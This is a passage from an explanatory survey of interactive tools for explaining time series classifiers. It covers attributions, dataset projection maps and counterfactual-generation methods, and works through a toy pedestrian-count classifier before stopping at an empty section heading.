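# Interactive tools for explaining time series classifiers: editing a series and watching the model respond

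## Time series classifiers and the explanations people are shown

A time series is a list of measurements in time order, such as the number of pedestrians who pass a street corner each hour. A time series classifier is a trained model that assigns such a list to one of several classes, usually with a probability for each. Hospitals can use one to diagnose heart rhythms from an electrocardiogram, and factories can use one to predict when a machine will need maintenance. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (Schlegel and Seidl, 2026) mentions both fields among those where the reason for a prediction matters as much as its accuracy. Many of these classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction from a network's weights, so researchers have developed separate methods for explaining predictions. A few have also built tools in which a user changes the series and sees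 how the prediction changes.

In the usual notation, which Håvardstun, Ferri and colleagues use in *XAI for Time Series Classification*, a series is T = {t₁, t₂, …, tₘ}, an ordered set of m real numbers, and the classifier is a function b that takes a series and returns a probability for each class. The classifier accepts any series of the right length, including one that someone has just drawn by hand, whereas a dataset holds only recorded series. Håvardstun and colleagues argue that this generally makes a model's classifications harder to explain than those of a real-world dataset.

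### A classifier small enough to check by hand

One of the datasets in their work records pedestrians at a street corner in Melbourne's Chinatown over 24 hours, and the task is to tell weekends from weekdays. A toy version of that task needs only six values, which stand for how busy the corner is in six successive stretches of the day, on a scale where 0 is empty and 1 is very busy. The toy classifier first computes a score:

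s = 4 × (mean of the first three values) − 2

and then turns the score into a probability:

P(weekend) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

The second formula is the logistic function, which converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A score of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a positive score becomes a higher probability, and a negative score becomes a lower one.

The series (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) represents a day with a quiet start and a busy end. The classifier uses only the first three values, which average 0.1, so s = 4 × 0.1 − 2 = −1.6. The probability of "weekend" is then 1/(1 + e^1.6), or about 0.17, so the predicted class is "weekday".

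The classifier's output doesn't depend on which day the series was actually recorded. If the series came from a wet Saturday, the output would still be "weekday" at 0.17, and an explanation would have to account for that output. Someone who knows Melbourne weekends well can therefore still be quite wrong about the model.

### Why a curve is hard to read

The classification is easy to explain using the formula, but a person who sees only the curve and the label has much less information. The toy series starts low and ends high, and the low start, the high end or the climb between them could be the reason it is labeled a weekday.

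Highlighting part of the input explains more in a photograph or a sentence than in a time series. Viewers immediately recognise a highlighted beak in a picture of a bird, or the word "dreadful" in a film review, but a highlighted stretch of curve has no such name. De Felice, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability in Deep Time Series Models Demands Semantic Alignment*, observe that clinicians may struggle to reason about "timestep 47" but can relate to "onset of tachycardia", the moment when the heart starts to race. Their other example is an engineer who watches a machine's temperature and thinks in terms of overheating and accumulated thermal stress, which are present in the readings but not labelled.

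*Visual Explanations with Attributions and Counterfactuals on Time Series Classification* (Schlegel, Oelke and colleagues, 2023) lists noise, sensor errors and arbitrary cuts between one series and the next as further problems with raw recordings, and classes time series as "non-intelligible" data. Experts often convert such data into another form, such as the frequencies that make up the signal, but the converted data can also take time to interpret.

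Much of this literature assumes that time series are hard to interpret but does not measure how hard. The difficulty surely varies with the reader, since a cardiologist sees things in an electrocardiogram that a layman does not. *Explaining Time Series Classifiers with PHAR* (2025), which presents a method for turning attributions into rules, describes even simple explanations as hard to interpret "without domain expertise". In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) chose artificial time series for a study of 200 people because participants could not fall back on visual intuition. With pictures, a participant may get the right answer by recognising the object and learn nothing from the explanation.

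### The kinds of explanation

A local explanation describes why the model made its prediction for one series, and a global explanation describes how the model behaves over a whole dataset. For the toy classifier, a local explanation is "The model classified this day as a weekday because its first three values average only 0.1", and a global one is "The model classifies a day as a weekend when its first three values average more than 0.5".

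Real models seldom allow a global explanation that short. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) describe a clinician evaluating a model that predicts blood pressure. She will not go through the entire dataset, so she needs a small, well-chosen set of examples. Sudden drops in pressure matter more to her than stable readings. Eini Porat and colleagues consider local explanation methods for time series relatively mature and global ones underdeveloped.

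An attribution gives each time point a score for how much it contributed to one prediction. Software usually draws these scores as a band of colour over the curve. In the toy classifier, raising any one of the first three values by 0.1 raises s by about 0.13, while raising any of the last three changes nothing. An attribution that measures this sensitivity therefore marks the first half of the curve and leaves the second half blank. A common alternative multiplies the sensitivity by the value itself, so the third time point, whose value is 0.0, scores zero even though the classifier uses it. Baer and colleagues note that on real models, too, attribution methods can disagree with one another and do not always reflect the model.

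A single time point may also be the wrong unit. The toy classifier, for example, uses only the average of the first three values. *ShapeX* (2025) introduces a method for scoring whole segments, based on the observation that classifications often depend more on key subsequences than on individual time steps. *CoLaX* (2026) describes a wider shift in research in that direction.

A counterfactual example is a changed version of a series, as close to the original as possible, that the model puts in another class. Schlegel and Seidl give the example of a patient whose heart-rate series a model has classified as "at risk". The counterfactual might be the same series with one spike slightly lower, which the model classifies as normal. For the toy series, adding 0.41 to each of the first three values gives (0.61, 0.51, 0.41, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7). The mean of those three values becomes 0.51, the score is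 0.04 and the probability of "weekend" is 0.51, just enough to change the class. Algorithms that look for counterfactuals differ in how they measure closeness and which changes they allow.

A prototype is a series chosen as typical of its class. It can be a real recording or an artificial series, such as the average of a group of similar series. Håvardstun and colleagues use real recordings. In the toy task, a weekday prototype would be a real day, quiet early and busy late, that resembles many other weekdays. It shows people what weekdays generally look like, but it may also lead them to conclude that a busy evening makes this classifier more likely to label a day a weekday, which is false.

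The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the model's predicted class changes. In the toy classifier, it consists of every series whose first three values average exactly 0.5, whatever the last three are. The first three values of the starting series average 0.1, so it is well on the weekday side, and the counterfactual example is just across the boundary. For a neural network that takes 24 hourly values, the boundary is a surface in 24 dimensions. No one can draw it, so a person can only locate it by trying inputs on both sides or having an algorithm do so.

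### From tables to curves

Trying inputs by hand is tedious without good software, which comes from a field called visual analytics. VisMaster's *Visual Analytics* (2010), a handbook from a European research programme, defines the field as combining automated analysis with interactive visualisation to help people understand very large and complex datasets and make decisions based on them. The computer analyses the data and displays the result. When the user zooms in, changes a setting or picks out a case, the computer analyses the data again. With a classifier, the user can move from an overview of many predictions to a single one and explore what would change it.

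The What-If Tool, which Wexler, Pushkarna and colleagues (2019) built at Google, is the best-known forerunner of the editing tools for time series. An earlier system, Prospector, let users change the values in a data point and see the effect on the prediction. The What-If Tool made this possible for many kinds of model, because it needs only their inputs and outputs, and it put the editor next to charts of the whole dataset.

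In its main demonstration, a neural network uses census records to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. For one person with capital gains of $3,411, the network's score for high income is 0.336. When the user changes the capital gains to $20,000 and runs the model again, the score rises to 0.991.

The edit correctly showed how one change affected one person's score, but a user who stopped there would wrongly conclude that higher capital gains mean a higher score. The tool can also find the most similar person in the dataset whom the model puts in the other class. (It calls this person a counterfactual, although the record is real and unaltered.) Here, that person was a high earner with no capital gains. A plot of the score over the full range of capital gains showed that, with this network, both zero and large gains go with high income, and small gains go with low income.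 About 90% of the records have no capital gains.

Wexler and colleagues also describe a machine learning researcher who, during ordinary work, edited data points by hand, then turned to the plots and noticed that one feature had no effect on any prediction. A bug had kept the feature from reaching the model in production, and no one had noticed it for some time. This case study shows that a tool of this kind can help an expert find a fault. Without a comparison group, it cannot show how often that happens or whether the researcher would have found the bug another way.

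The What-If Tool suits tables best, since a user can edit numbers and categories one by one but can change an image only by replacing it. Each value in a time series is also a number that a user could retype, but a day of hourly counts is hard to understand as 24 separate boxes. The values also depend on one another. A user can raise the capital gains in a census record without changing the age, but Schlegel and Seidl point out that a change at one time point may require changes at others to keep the series realistic. Tools for time series therefore let the user edit the curve directly. The Konstanz tool, by Schlegel and colleagues, combines an editable curve with a map of the whole dataset, and they liken the editing step to the What-If Tool. In the Bergen tool, by Håvardstun and colleagues, the user starts from a prototype, sees a counterfactual example beside it, and changes individual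 points.

### Who uses these tools

Model developers build and repair classifiers. They look for errors in the data and the model, and can usually inspect the code if a curve puzzles them. Domain experts, such as maintenance engineers or doctors, apply a model that someone else has trained. They know what the measurements mean but may know little about how the model works. Lay people had no part in building the model and may never have asked for a prediction, but it affects them. According to *GFGE* (2026), a framework for explanation methods, these groups have different questions: a developer may inspect data quality, a domain expert may check a prediction against professional knowledge, and the person affected may want the reason for the result or a way to get a different one.

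The groups overlap, and other authors divide them differently. *Visual Analytics in Deep Learning* (2018), a survey of visual tools for neural networks, divides people by technical knowledge into developers, model users and non-experts. A doctor could be a non-expert on that scale yet be the person best able to judge whether the basis for a classifier's prediction is medically sound.

Wexler and colleagues at first hoped to reach data journalists, activists and civil society groups. But their tool required a trained model and a dataset, so its users turned out to be computer science students, data scientists, product managers and others with some experience of machine learning. The Konstanz tool is explicitly for domain experts and data scientists, and Schlegel and colleagues address lay users only to a limited extent.

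The Bergen tool is the exception. One of its authors works at Eviny, a Norwegian energy company, and the examples come from there. A car owner gets a message that charging data suggests a fault in the car, or a home owner gets one saying that the household's power consumption is unusual. Owners who do not trust the message will ignore it, and those who trust it without understanding it will not know what to tell the repair shop or which appliance to check. Håvardstun and colleagues are unsure how much untrained people can learn about a time series classifier from examples.

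An editable curve lets people test a guess about the classifier. Someone who suspects that busy evenings make it label a day a weekday can flatten the evening of the toy series, see the probability stay at 0.17, and drop the idea. To learn from such edits, a person needs to have the right suspicion, choose an edit that tests it, and draw a conclusion that also predicts the output for series they haven't seen. The census example shows how easily people get the last step wrong, even when there is only one number to change, so it is unclear whether editing a series teaches them how the classifier works.

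## Feature importance across a dataset, and switching to a single series

Before editing a series, a user has to choose one from hundreds or thousands and needs a guess to test about the classifier. An overview of the whole dataset can help with both. Such overviews are usually built from local attributions.

### Averaging attributions

The simplest way to combine attributions is to compute them for every series and take the mean score at each time point. This works well for the toy pedestrian classifier because each time point stands for the same stretch of the day in every series. Every attribution marks the first three values, and so does the average.

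In many recordings, the decisive pattern can occur anywhere. Suppose a classifier detects a bump that covers 30 steps in a series of 200, and the bump is equally likely to start at any step that leaves room for it. There are 200 − 30 + 1 = 171 such steps. Suppose also that every attribution is perfect, with a score of 1 on the bump and 0 everywhere else. Any step from 30 to 171 lies inside the bump for 30 of the 171 possible starts, so its average score is

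30 / 171 ≈ 0.18

The average drops towards the two ends, reaching 1/171, or about 0.006, at the first and last steps. Someone looking at this curve would think the classifier weights most of the series about equally, although every attribution behind it correctly marks just 30 steps. More data would only make the plateau smoother.

One remedy is to describe patterns instead of positions. *L2GTX* (Mekonnen, Longo and colleagues, 2026) replaces time points with events (rises, falls, peaks and troughs). For each series, it makes many altered copies, counts the events in each copy, and fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's output from the counts. The weights show how important the events are. It then merges similar events across series and lists, for each class, when they typically happen and how much their timing varies. But it also uses timing to decide which events are similar,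 so a bump at a random position would still come out as one peak with widely varying timing, or as several separate peaks.

On FordA, a benchmark collection of engine-noise recordings, the linear models achieve an average R² of about 0.67 for one network and 0.61 to 0.63 for another, where 1 would be a perfect fit. These figures measure how well the linear models fit before the method merges any events, so merging can affect them only by changing which series the method selects. The figures hardly change with the amount of merging, and Mekonnen and colleagues conclude that merging does not reduce faithfulness. However, the figures can't show whether the merged summary describes the classifier well.

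Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SigTime*, deal with position more directly. They compare a short shape S with every stretch s′ of the same length in a series T, and keep the smallest distance:

distance(S, T) = min over s′ of dist(S, s′)

Comparing a 30-step shape with a 200-step series at every possible position takes 171 comparisons, so a bump gives a close match wherever it occurs. However, the method learns its shapes while training its own classifier, so it doesn't explain one the user already has. The method's classifier also receives statistics such as the median, so it doesn't rely on the shapes alone.

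Another remedy, which comes from work on images, is to keep the attributions separate and look for groups among them. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019) introduced a technique that computes a heat map of the important pixels for every image and then groups similar heat maps. Each group suggests a strategy the classifier uses, and an unusual group may reveal that the classifier relies on something that merely tends to appear alongside the object. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, points out that a two-dimensional map can replace the groups. In its example, which uses a model that predicts the strength of concrete, one region of the map contains mixes that the model rates as strong because they have a lot of cement, and another contains mixes that it rates as weak because the concrete is young.

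The Konstanz tool applies this approach to time series. Before the user sees anything, it computes the attributions, ranks the attribution methods, draws the maps and scores them.

### Ranking the attribution methods

The tool offers nine attribution methods. Some use the network's gradients, while others alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. Each method scores every point in a series, which gives 500 scores for one FordA series and 660,000 for the 1,320 series in the FordA test set.

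Because the methods can disagree, Schlegel and colleagues rank them with a perturbation analysis. The software changes the points that a method scores highest, reruns the classifier, and measures how far accuracy falls. It can also change randomly chosen points for comparison. If changing the top-scoring points lowers accuracy no more than changing random ones, the method has not found what the classifier relies on.

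The test result depends heavily on the replacement value. The toy weekday (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) has a weekend probability of 0.17, and a correct attribution marks its first three values. Setting them to zero lowers the probability to 0.12, so the prediction is still "weekday" and accuracy doesn't change. A wrong attribution that marks the last three values would do equally well on this test. If the software replaces each marked value v with 1 − v, the first three values become 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, and the probability rises to 0.83. The correct attribution then flips the prediction, while the wrong one still has no effect.

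Schlegel and colleagues acknowledge that a time series seldom has a neutral value that can stand for missing information, as a black patch can in a photograph. Their tool therefore offers different kinds of perturbation, including some that change whole stretches of a series, and ranks the methods in a table, with the best at the top. They note that the ranking still depends on the perturbation settings.

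XAIVIER, a web application for machine learning experts developed by Šimić, Partl and Sabol (2023), is built around this kind of ranking. *XAIVIER the Savior* cites the group's earlier finding that perturbing points in only one order gives unreliable rankings for time series. XAIVIER uses both orders, tracking the classifier's output as it changes points first from most to least important, then from least to most. If the scores are right, the output should fall quickly in the first case and stay high for a long time in the second.

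The software uses the two curves to compute how consistently and how widely a method separates relevant from irrelevant points. The sum of these two measures runs from −2 to 2. XAIVIER preselects whichever of the eleven methods has the highest sum. It advises against methods with a measure near zero, since they don't separate relevant points from irrelevant ones. It also advises caution when a sum is strongly negative, because the method then systematically mixes up the two.

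Two machine learning experts tried XAIVIER while thinking aloud. Both found the pattern that the classifier used to detect abnormal series. Both mistakenly read the most negative score as the worst, even though they had read the instructions. They trusted the ranking more after seeing that the recommended methods gave cleaner pictures than the others. That is a poor reason to trust it, since a clean picture can misrepresent the model.

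### Drawing and scoring the maps

The Konstanz tool draws a map by treating the 500 scores of each series as a point in 500 dimensions and projecting it to two. It has eight projection techniques, including principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the data vary most, and t-SNE and UMAP, which are designed to keep close neighbours together and give much less weight to larger distances. The tool also projects the recordings, five transformations of them such as their frequencies, and the activations (the numbers in the network's last layer before the output). The nine attribution methods and five transformations alone make 8 × (9 + 5) = 112 maps.

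Nobody will study over a hundred scatter plots, so the tool scores each one by how well it separates the classes. One ingredient is the Davies–Bouldin score, which for two classes is

(spread of class 1 + spread of class 2) / distance between their centres

Lower values are better. The other measure is the distance between the centres itself. The tool computes both measures with the true labels and again with the predicted labels, and gives more weight to the predicted ones. It then hides the plots that score badly and shrinks other weak ones.

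This keeps the screen manageable, but it can hide the most informative plots. For example, a plot might show three tight clumps on a line, at −3, 0 and 3. The classifier calls the series in the middle clump normal and those in the two outer clumps abnormal, for two different reasons. Someone studying a map of attributions would hope to discover this, and the plot shows it clearly. But both classes have their centre at 0, so the distance between centres is zero and the plot gets the worst possible score. Jeon, Kuo and colleagues (2023), in *Classes are not Clusters*, make the general point that one class can consist of several clusters and that several classes can share one.

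A high score can also be less informative than it seems. The network chooses a class by comparing weighted sums of its activations, so the two predicted classes must lie on opposite sides of a flat surface in activation space, and some separation on that map is built in. Attributions can also separate because software often computes them for whichever class the model predicted. In the toy classifier, raising an early value raises the probability of "weekend" and lowers that of "weekday". The attributions for early values would be positive for every predicted weekend and negative for every predicted weekday, and the map would show two clean clusters even though the classifier applies the same rule to every day.

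A map doesn't fully solve the problem of the moving bump either. Most projections compare step 40 of one series with step 40 of another. With perfect attributions, any two series whose bumps don't overlap are the same distance apart (√60, or about 7.7), and a projection that preserves neighbours would arrange the series by the bump's position. Schlegel and colleagues found that attributions mostly marked single points, although they had expected whole regions of a curve. If each attribution marks only one point, moving the pattern by a single step removes all overlap.

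The user can colour the dots by true class, by predicted class, or by type of result, which separates correct predictions from each kind of error. Colouring by prediction helps a user look for the model's boundaries. Colouring by result makes it easy to spot errors such as an abnormal engine misclassified as normal, whose dot lies deep among those of normal engines.

### From a dot to a curve and back

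The Konstanz tool connects the two levels through linked views. Hovering over a dot highlights the same series in every other plot. Dragging the mouse across a group of dots adds their curves to a second view, where background colours show the attributions. The tool has no separate button for switching from a global explanation to a local one. If nothing on the maps looks worth examining, the user can click a cell in a table of right and wrong predictions and choose a series from there. In the second view, the user can edit a curve by hand or have an algorithm generate a counterfactual example, and then project the new series back onto the maps.

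Schlegel and colleagues demonstrate the full workflow on FordA, where the task is to tell normal engine noise from abnormal. Their network classifies 89.31% of the test series correctly. The map of the raw recordings is little help. On the map of activations, the series form two clusters with a fairly large overlap, and they guess that a decision boundary runs between the clusters.

To test it, they select one misclassified series and one correctly classified series, both of which the network classifies quite confidently. Native Guide, an algorithm that starts from a similar recorded series, then generates a counterfactual for each. For the misclassified series, it must change a fairly large part of the curve, and the network is still not very confident about the new class. For the correctly classified one, a slight change makes the network confidently predict the wrong class.

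On the maps, a cross marks each counterfactual and a line connects it to the original. Both counterfactuals lie on the other side of the supposed boundary on the map of activations. They are even further from the original on the map of attributions, but very close to it on the map of raw recordings. Schlegel and colleagues conclude that they have found a decision boundary.

The guess could have failed if a counterfactual had landed back among its old neighbours, but that was unlikely wherever exactly the boundary runs. The clusters already matched the predicted classes, and a counterfactual has a different predicted class by definition. The network's confidence in its wrong prediction also suggests that one counterfactual ended up well past the boundary. A user could locate the boundary more precisely by moving from the original to the counterfactual in small steps and noting where the prediction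 changes. Even then, the map wouldn't show what matters in the engine noise. Schlegel and colleagues say that interpreting the changed segments takes further knowledge of the data.

The projection technique affects this step too. PCA uses a fixed formula that can place any new series on the existing map. Standard t-SNE has no such formula, so the software has to either approximate a position or redraw the whole map, which may move the old points.

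XAIVIER has two tabs. One lists the series with their predictions, and a "show explanation" toggle colours the curves by importance. From there the user can open a detail view, which enlarges one series and previews the attributions from every method. The other tab ranks the explanation methods across the whole dataset. Neither tab gives a global explanation of the classifier, so to learn how it behaves in general, users have to look through many coloured curves for common patterns.

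Šimić and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional data scientist whose model detects faulty semiconductor wafers. The model is 100% accurate on the training and validation data but does very badly on new data from the customer. The coloured curves show that it reacts to a sharp spike at the end of the abnormal series, which turns out to be an artefact. After the data scientist cuts off the last few points and retrains the model, it performs well. The spike is easy to see because it is always in the same place, and a plain average of the attributions would have shown it too.

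One of SigTime's linked panels shows the whole dataset and the learned shapes. The next has two tabs. One charts how closely all the series match each shape, and the other gives each series its own row. Selecting a row draws that series in the last panel, with the shapes laid over the stretches they match best. *TimeTuner* (Hao, Shi and colleagues, 2023) links several views in a similar way for models that forecast a series.

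### Whether the clusters are real

Reducing 500 numbers to two nearly always distorts the data, so a cluster or a gap on the map may come from the projection rather than the classifier. Schlegel and colleagues mention badly chosen UMAP settings as one source of this risk. To address it, they show several projection techniques side by side. They argue that clusters which appear under very different techniques reflect properties that the series really share.

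Good settings alone would not remove the risk. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (Bergam, Snoeck and Verma, 2025) proves that a t-SNE map can't always show how strongly the data cluster. t-SNE turns the distance d between two points into a weight, exp(−d²/2σ²), and divides it by the sum of the weights between the first point and all the others. Adding a constant to every squared distance multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which the division cancels.

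Suppose the squared distances are 1 within clusters and 4 between them, so points in different clusters are twice as far apart as points in the same one. Adding 100 to each squared distance gives 101 and 104, so the distances become 10.05 and 10.20, a difference of about 1.5%. Both datasets have exactly the same possible t-SNE maps. The groups exist in both, since the order of the distances hasn't changed, but on a map of attributions, two nearly identical strategies could look as distinct as two completely different ones.

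Running the same technique repeatedly isn't a reliable check either. Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026), in *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, ran UMAP up to 1,000 times on each of 31 datasets. The number of apparent clusters in one dataset changed from run to run. Another dataset was a single round cloud of random points with no clusters, yet its maps were nearly identical every time, with the same false dense and sparse areas. Adding 1% or 5% random noise to the data before each run, and then taking each point's median position, reduced such false patterns with little loss in overall map quality.

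Comparing different techniques, as the Konstanz tool does, is a better check if they don't share a bias. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers and the evidence on which technique suits which task. They find that t-SNE and UMAP are good for finding clusters but that both tend to exaggerate the distance between classes, so agreement between them adds little evidence that the classes are separate. They find PCA better for judging separation. On FordA, the PCA maps of the attributions also showed the two predicted classes diverging, which is much better support for the reading by Schlegel and colleagues.

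The tool's scoring weakens this check, however. It gives higher scores to plots in which the classes are far apart, which favours techniques that exaggerate the distance, and it hides plots in which the classes overlap. Hiding these makes the remaining plots more likely to agree, so a user who relies on agreement between projections needs to see the hidden plots as well.

Gaps need the same caution as clusters, since a user may mistake an empty strip on the map for the decision boundary. Ros, Arleo and Paulovich (2026), in *Measuring Distortion in the Empty Regions of Dimensionality Reduction Scatterplots*, propose a way to check them. They divide the map into triangles with data points at the corners, and compare each triangle's share of the total area with its share when the same three points are joined in the original data. The difference, divided by the larger share, measures the distortion.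 If a triangle takes up 10% of the map but only 2% of the original area, the result is (0.10 − 0.02) / 0.10 = 0.8, so the projection has greatly stretched that gap.

Even a gap that passes this test only shows where the dataset has no series. Suppose the first three values of the toy series never average between 0.2 and 0.4 on any recorded day. An accurate map would have a gap there, but the classifier changes its prediction at 0.5, inside the cluster of busier days.

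## Counterfactual examples made by an algorithm

Maps of a dataset show only roughly where a model's prediction changes. A counterfactual example is a specific point on the other side of the decision boundary, and an algorithm can choose from countless such points.

### The task and the criteria

Let T be a series that the classifier puts in class c, and let d measure the distance between two series. The task is to find the series T′ that

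minimises d(T, T′), provided that the predicted class of T′ is not c.

Researchers call a counterfactual valid if it changes the model's prediction. Refoyo and Luengo (2025) argue in *Multi-SpaCE* that validity should be a strict requirement, because a counterfactual's other qualities don't matter if the prediction hasn't changed. Many algorithms treat validity as one goal among several and sometimes return a series that the model still assigns to the original class.

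*Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification* (Delaney, Greene and Keane, 2020) sets out four further criteria. Proximity means that T′ is close to T. Sparsity means that little of the series changes, and for time series the changes should be in one continuous stretch rather than at scattered points. Plausibility means that T′ resembles series that could really occur. Diversity means that counterfactuals for the same T differ from one another, because different users may find different ones helpful.

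The criteria conflict even in the toy pedestrian classifier. It labels a day a weekend once the first three values add up to more than 1.5. In the weekday (0.2, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7) they add up to 0.3, so adding a total of 1.23 to them, in any proportions, gives a weekend probability of 0.51. Here are three ways to do it, all of which leave the last three values alone:

| New first three values | Values changed | Manhattan distance | Euclidean distance |
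|---|---|---|---|
| 0.61, 0.51, 0.41 | 3 | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| 1.00, 0.53, 0.00 | 2 | 1.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.43, 0.10, 0.00 | 1 | 1.23 | 1.23 |

Manhattan distance is the sum of the changes, and it is the same for all three days. Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, which penalises one large change more than several small ones, so it is smallest for the first day. The last day is the sparsest, but it needs a crowd far beyond "very busy". The choice of distance measure therefore partly determines what the explanation looks like.

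### Minimising a loss

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed the method that many later ones build on. They had tables in mind, such as loan applications. Their method combines the two parts of the task in one number, the loss:

L(T′) = λ × (f(T′) − y′)² + d(T, T′)

Here f(T′) is the model's output for the altered series and y′ is the output the user wants. The first term is large when the output is far from y′, the second is large when T′ is far from T, and λ sets the balance between them. The software finds the T′ with the lowest loss for one value of λ. If the output is too far from y′, the software raises λ and searches again.

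For the toy weekday, suppose y′ is a weekend probability of 0.51 and d is the Manhattan distance. Leaving the day unchanged gives a loss of about 0.12λ, and any of the three days in the table gives 1.23. With λ = 1, the unchanged day has the lowest loss. With λ = 20, the day with the lowest loss has a weekend probability of about 0.43, so it is still classified as a weekday. The lowest-loss day is classified as a weekend only when λ exceeds 150. Delaney and colleagues mention as a known weakness that λ tends to grow towards infinity, which can make the search unstable.

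Wachter and colleagues also divide the change in each feature by how much that feature typically varies in the dataset:

d(T, T′) = Σ |Tₖ − T′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of feature k, the median distance of its values from their median. A large change to a volatile feature therefore counts no more than a small change to a stable one. Minimising a sum of absolute changes also tends to leave most features unchanged. For a table with eight columns, the explanation is then a short, readable sentence about one or two of them. In a time series, however, the features are time points, and a formula that treats them as independent cannot penalise a spike between two steady values.

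### Native Guide

Delaney and colleagues developed Native Guide to avoid such spikes by copying values from a real recording. Both the Konstanz tool and the Bergen tool use it. Native Guide first finds the series closest to T that belongs to another class, which serves as the guide. It then uses attribution scores to locate the most important short window and copies the guide's values for that window into T. If the predicted class stays the same, it widens the window and tries again. In the worst case, the window covers the whole series and the software returns the guide itself.

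Suppose the nearest weekend to the toy weekday is (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8). The first three values are equally important, so the window can start at the first.

- Copying one value gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7), with a weekend probability of 0.31.
- Copying two gives (0.8, 0.7, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7). The first three values now average exactly 0.5 and the probability is exactly 0.50, a tie.
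- Copying three gives (0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7). The probability is 0.69 and the predicted class is "weekend".

The Manhattan distance is 1.8, although 1.23 would have been enough. Native Guide can overshoot the boundary because it copies whole values, but this also means that every value comes from a recorded day.

The combined series can still be unrealistic. For a second counterfactual, the software can use the next-nearest weekend as the guide, say (0.9, 0.9, 0.5, 0.4, 0.8, 0.9). Copying two values is now enough to produce (0.9, 0.9, 0.0, 0.6, 0.9, 0.7), with a probability of 0.60. At the edge of the copied window, the street goes from packed to deserted in a single step, which happens on neither of the original days.

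Delaney and colleagues compared Native Guide with the method of Wachter and colleagues on five datasets, including the Chinatown pedestrian counts, using a convolutional neural network classifier. Both methods produced series significantly closer to the original, by Manhattan and by Euclidean distance, than the nearest recording of the other class was. But by the largest change at any single point, the Wachter method did consistently worse than that nearest recording, and its counterfactuals often had erratic spikes.

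They then checked plausibility with four versions of a program that detects unusual series. Native Guide had the lower share of unusual counterfactuals in 18 of the 20 comparisons, with one tie and one loss. On the Chinatown data, the four detectors marked between 0% and 37% of Native Guide's counterfactuals as unusual, and between 11% and 87% of the older method's. The ranking is fairly solid, but the shares are too uncertain to show how many of Native Guide's pedestrian days are realistic.

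### The methods available now

Schlegel and Seidl survey the methods that have followed and sort them into six families. The ratings below are theirs.

| Family | How it makes a counterfactual | Sparsity | Realism | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | Minimises a loss over the values of the series | Low | Low to medium | Low |
| Evolutionary | Breeds and mutates many candidates, keeping the best | High | Medium to high | High |
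| Instance-based | Adapts a real series of another class, as Native Guide does | Medium to high | High | Medium |
| Latent space | Alters a compressed version of the series and decodes it | Medium | High | Medium to high |
| Segment-based | Changes or replaces characteristic stretches | High | High | Medium |
| Hybrid | Combines several of these | High | High | Medium to high |

Schlegel and Seidl based these ratings on published results and their own judgement, so the ratings are only a rough guide. They also ran methods themselves and found that evolutionary methods changed as little as 10% of a series, while unconstrained optimisation could change over 70% of the time points. It changed each point by so little that the counterfactual may look just like the original on a screen. But evolutionary methods have reported times of minutes to hours for one series, which is too slow for a tool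 that has to respond while the user waits.

Multi-SpaCE, an evolutionary method by Refoyo and Luengo, copies from the nearest series of another class, as Native Guide does, but it can copy several windows instead of only one. Each candidate is a list of zeros and ones that marks which time points to copy, and mutations lengthen or shorten the marked stretches. The method returns a set of counterfactuals, none of which beats another on every criterion. The three days in the first table would form such a set if the criteria were sparsity and Euclidean distance. The user then has to choose one, which is more transparent than letting a hidden formula choose but also more work.

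To make comparison easier, Schlegel and Seidl published CFTS, a software library that implements more than 20 methods from all six families. A researcher can run them on the same classifier and series, overlay the resulting curves, and score each method on validity, proximity, sparsity, plausibility, diversity and stability under small disturbances.

All of these describe the curves rather than what a person gets from them. Schlegel and Seidl write that most research has concentrated on algorithms rather than human factors, and they call for studies of whether clinicians and other users find counterfactuals useful. They do mention that human evaluation, along with numerical measures, confirmed that two newer methods produce more realistic series. But a person can judge that a curve looks real without learning anything about the classifier.

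### EXTREMUM

Running these algorithms usually takes programming skills that doctors and engineers may not have. In *EXTREMUM*, Lakes, Quintero and Papapetrou (2025) present a web application that lets users run two existing packages, Glacier and Wildboar, through menus and charts. They consider the Konstanz map tool, the closest predecessor to their application, too technical for practitioners because its users have to interpret projections of activations and attributions.

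The user first picks a dataset. The application comes with five: two of heart recordings and one each of hand movements, Italian electricity demand and engine noise. The user then chooses a classifier, which is already trained in the public version. In a local installation, the user can upload data and train a new one. Glacier works with a small convolutional network, while Wildboar explains nearest-neighbour classifiers and shapelet forests, which are sets of decision trees that check for short characteristic shapes. Finally, the user selects a series and sees its counterfactual drawn with the original.

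Glacier gives the user some influence over where the changes fall. Wang (2024), in *Glacier*, describes it as a gradient search, which follows the slope of the classifier's output, with extra penalties for changing certain parts of the series. EXTREMUM offers four settings:

- The unconstrained setting allows changes anywhere.
- The example-specific setting steers them towards the segments that matter most for this one series.
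- The global setting steers them towards segments that matter across all the test series.
- The uniform setting discourages change equally everywhere.

Switching between the settings can show that more than one stretch of the series matters to the classification. This is the case if the class still changes when the penalties push the edits into a different stretch.

Wang tested Glacier on 40 datasets against three competitors. Glacier did better on proximity and on keeping the changes compact, and its validity was comparable to the best competitor's. But Refoyo and Luengo report that Glacier often fails to change the class, because validity is only one term in its loss. Both findings can be right if the competitors often failed too. A failure could confuse someone using a web application, since the curve on the screen would look like any other counterfactual.

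Lakes and colleagues hope the application will help practitioners who assess patient data, but they present no test with users.

### Galactica and clusters of series

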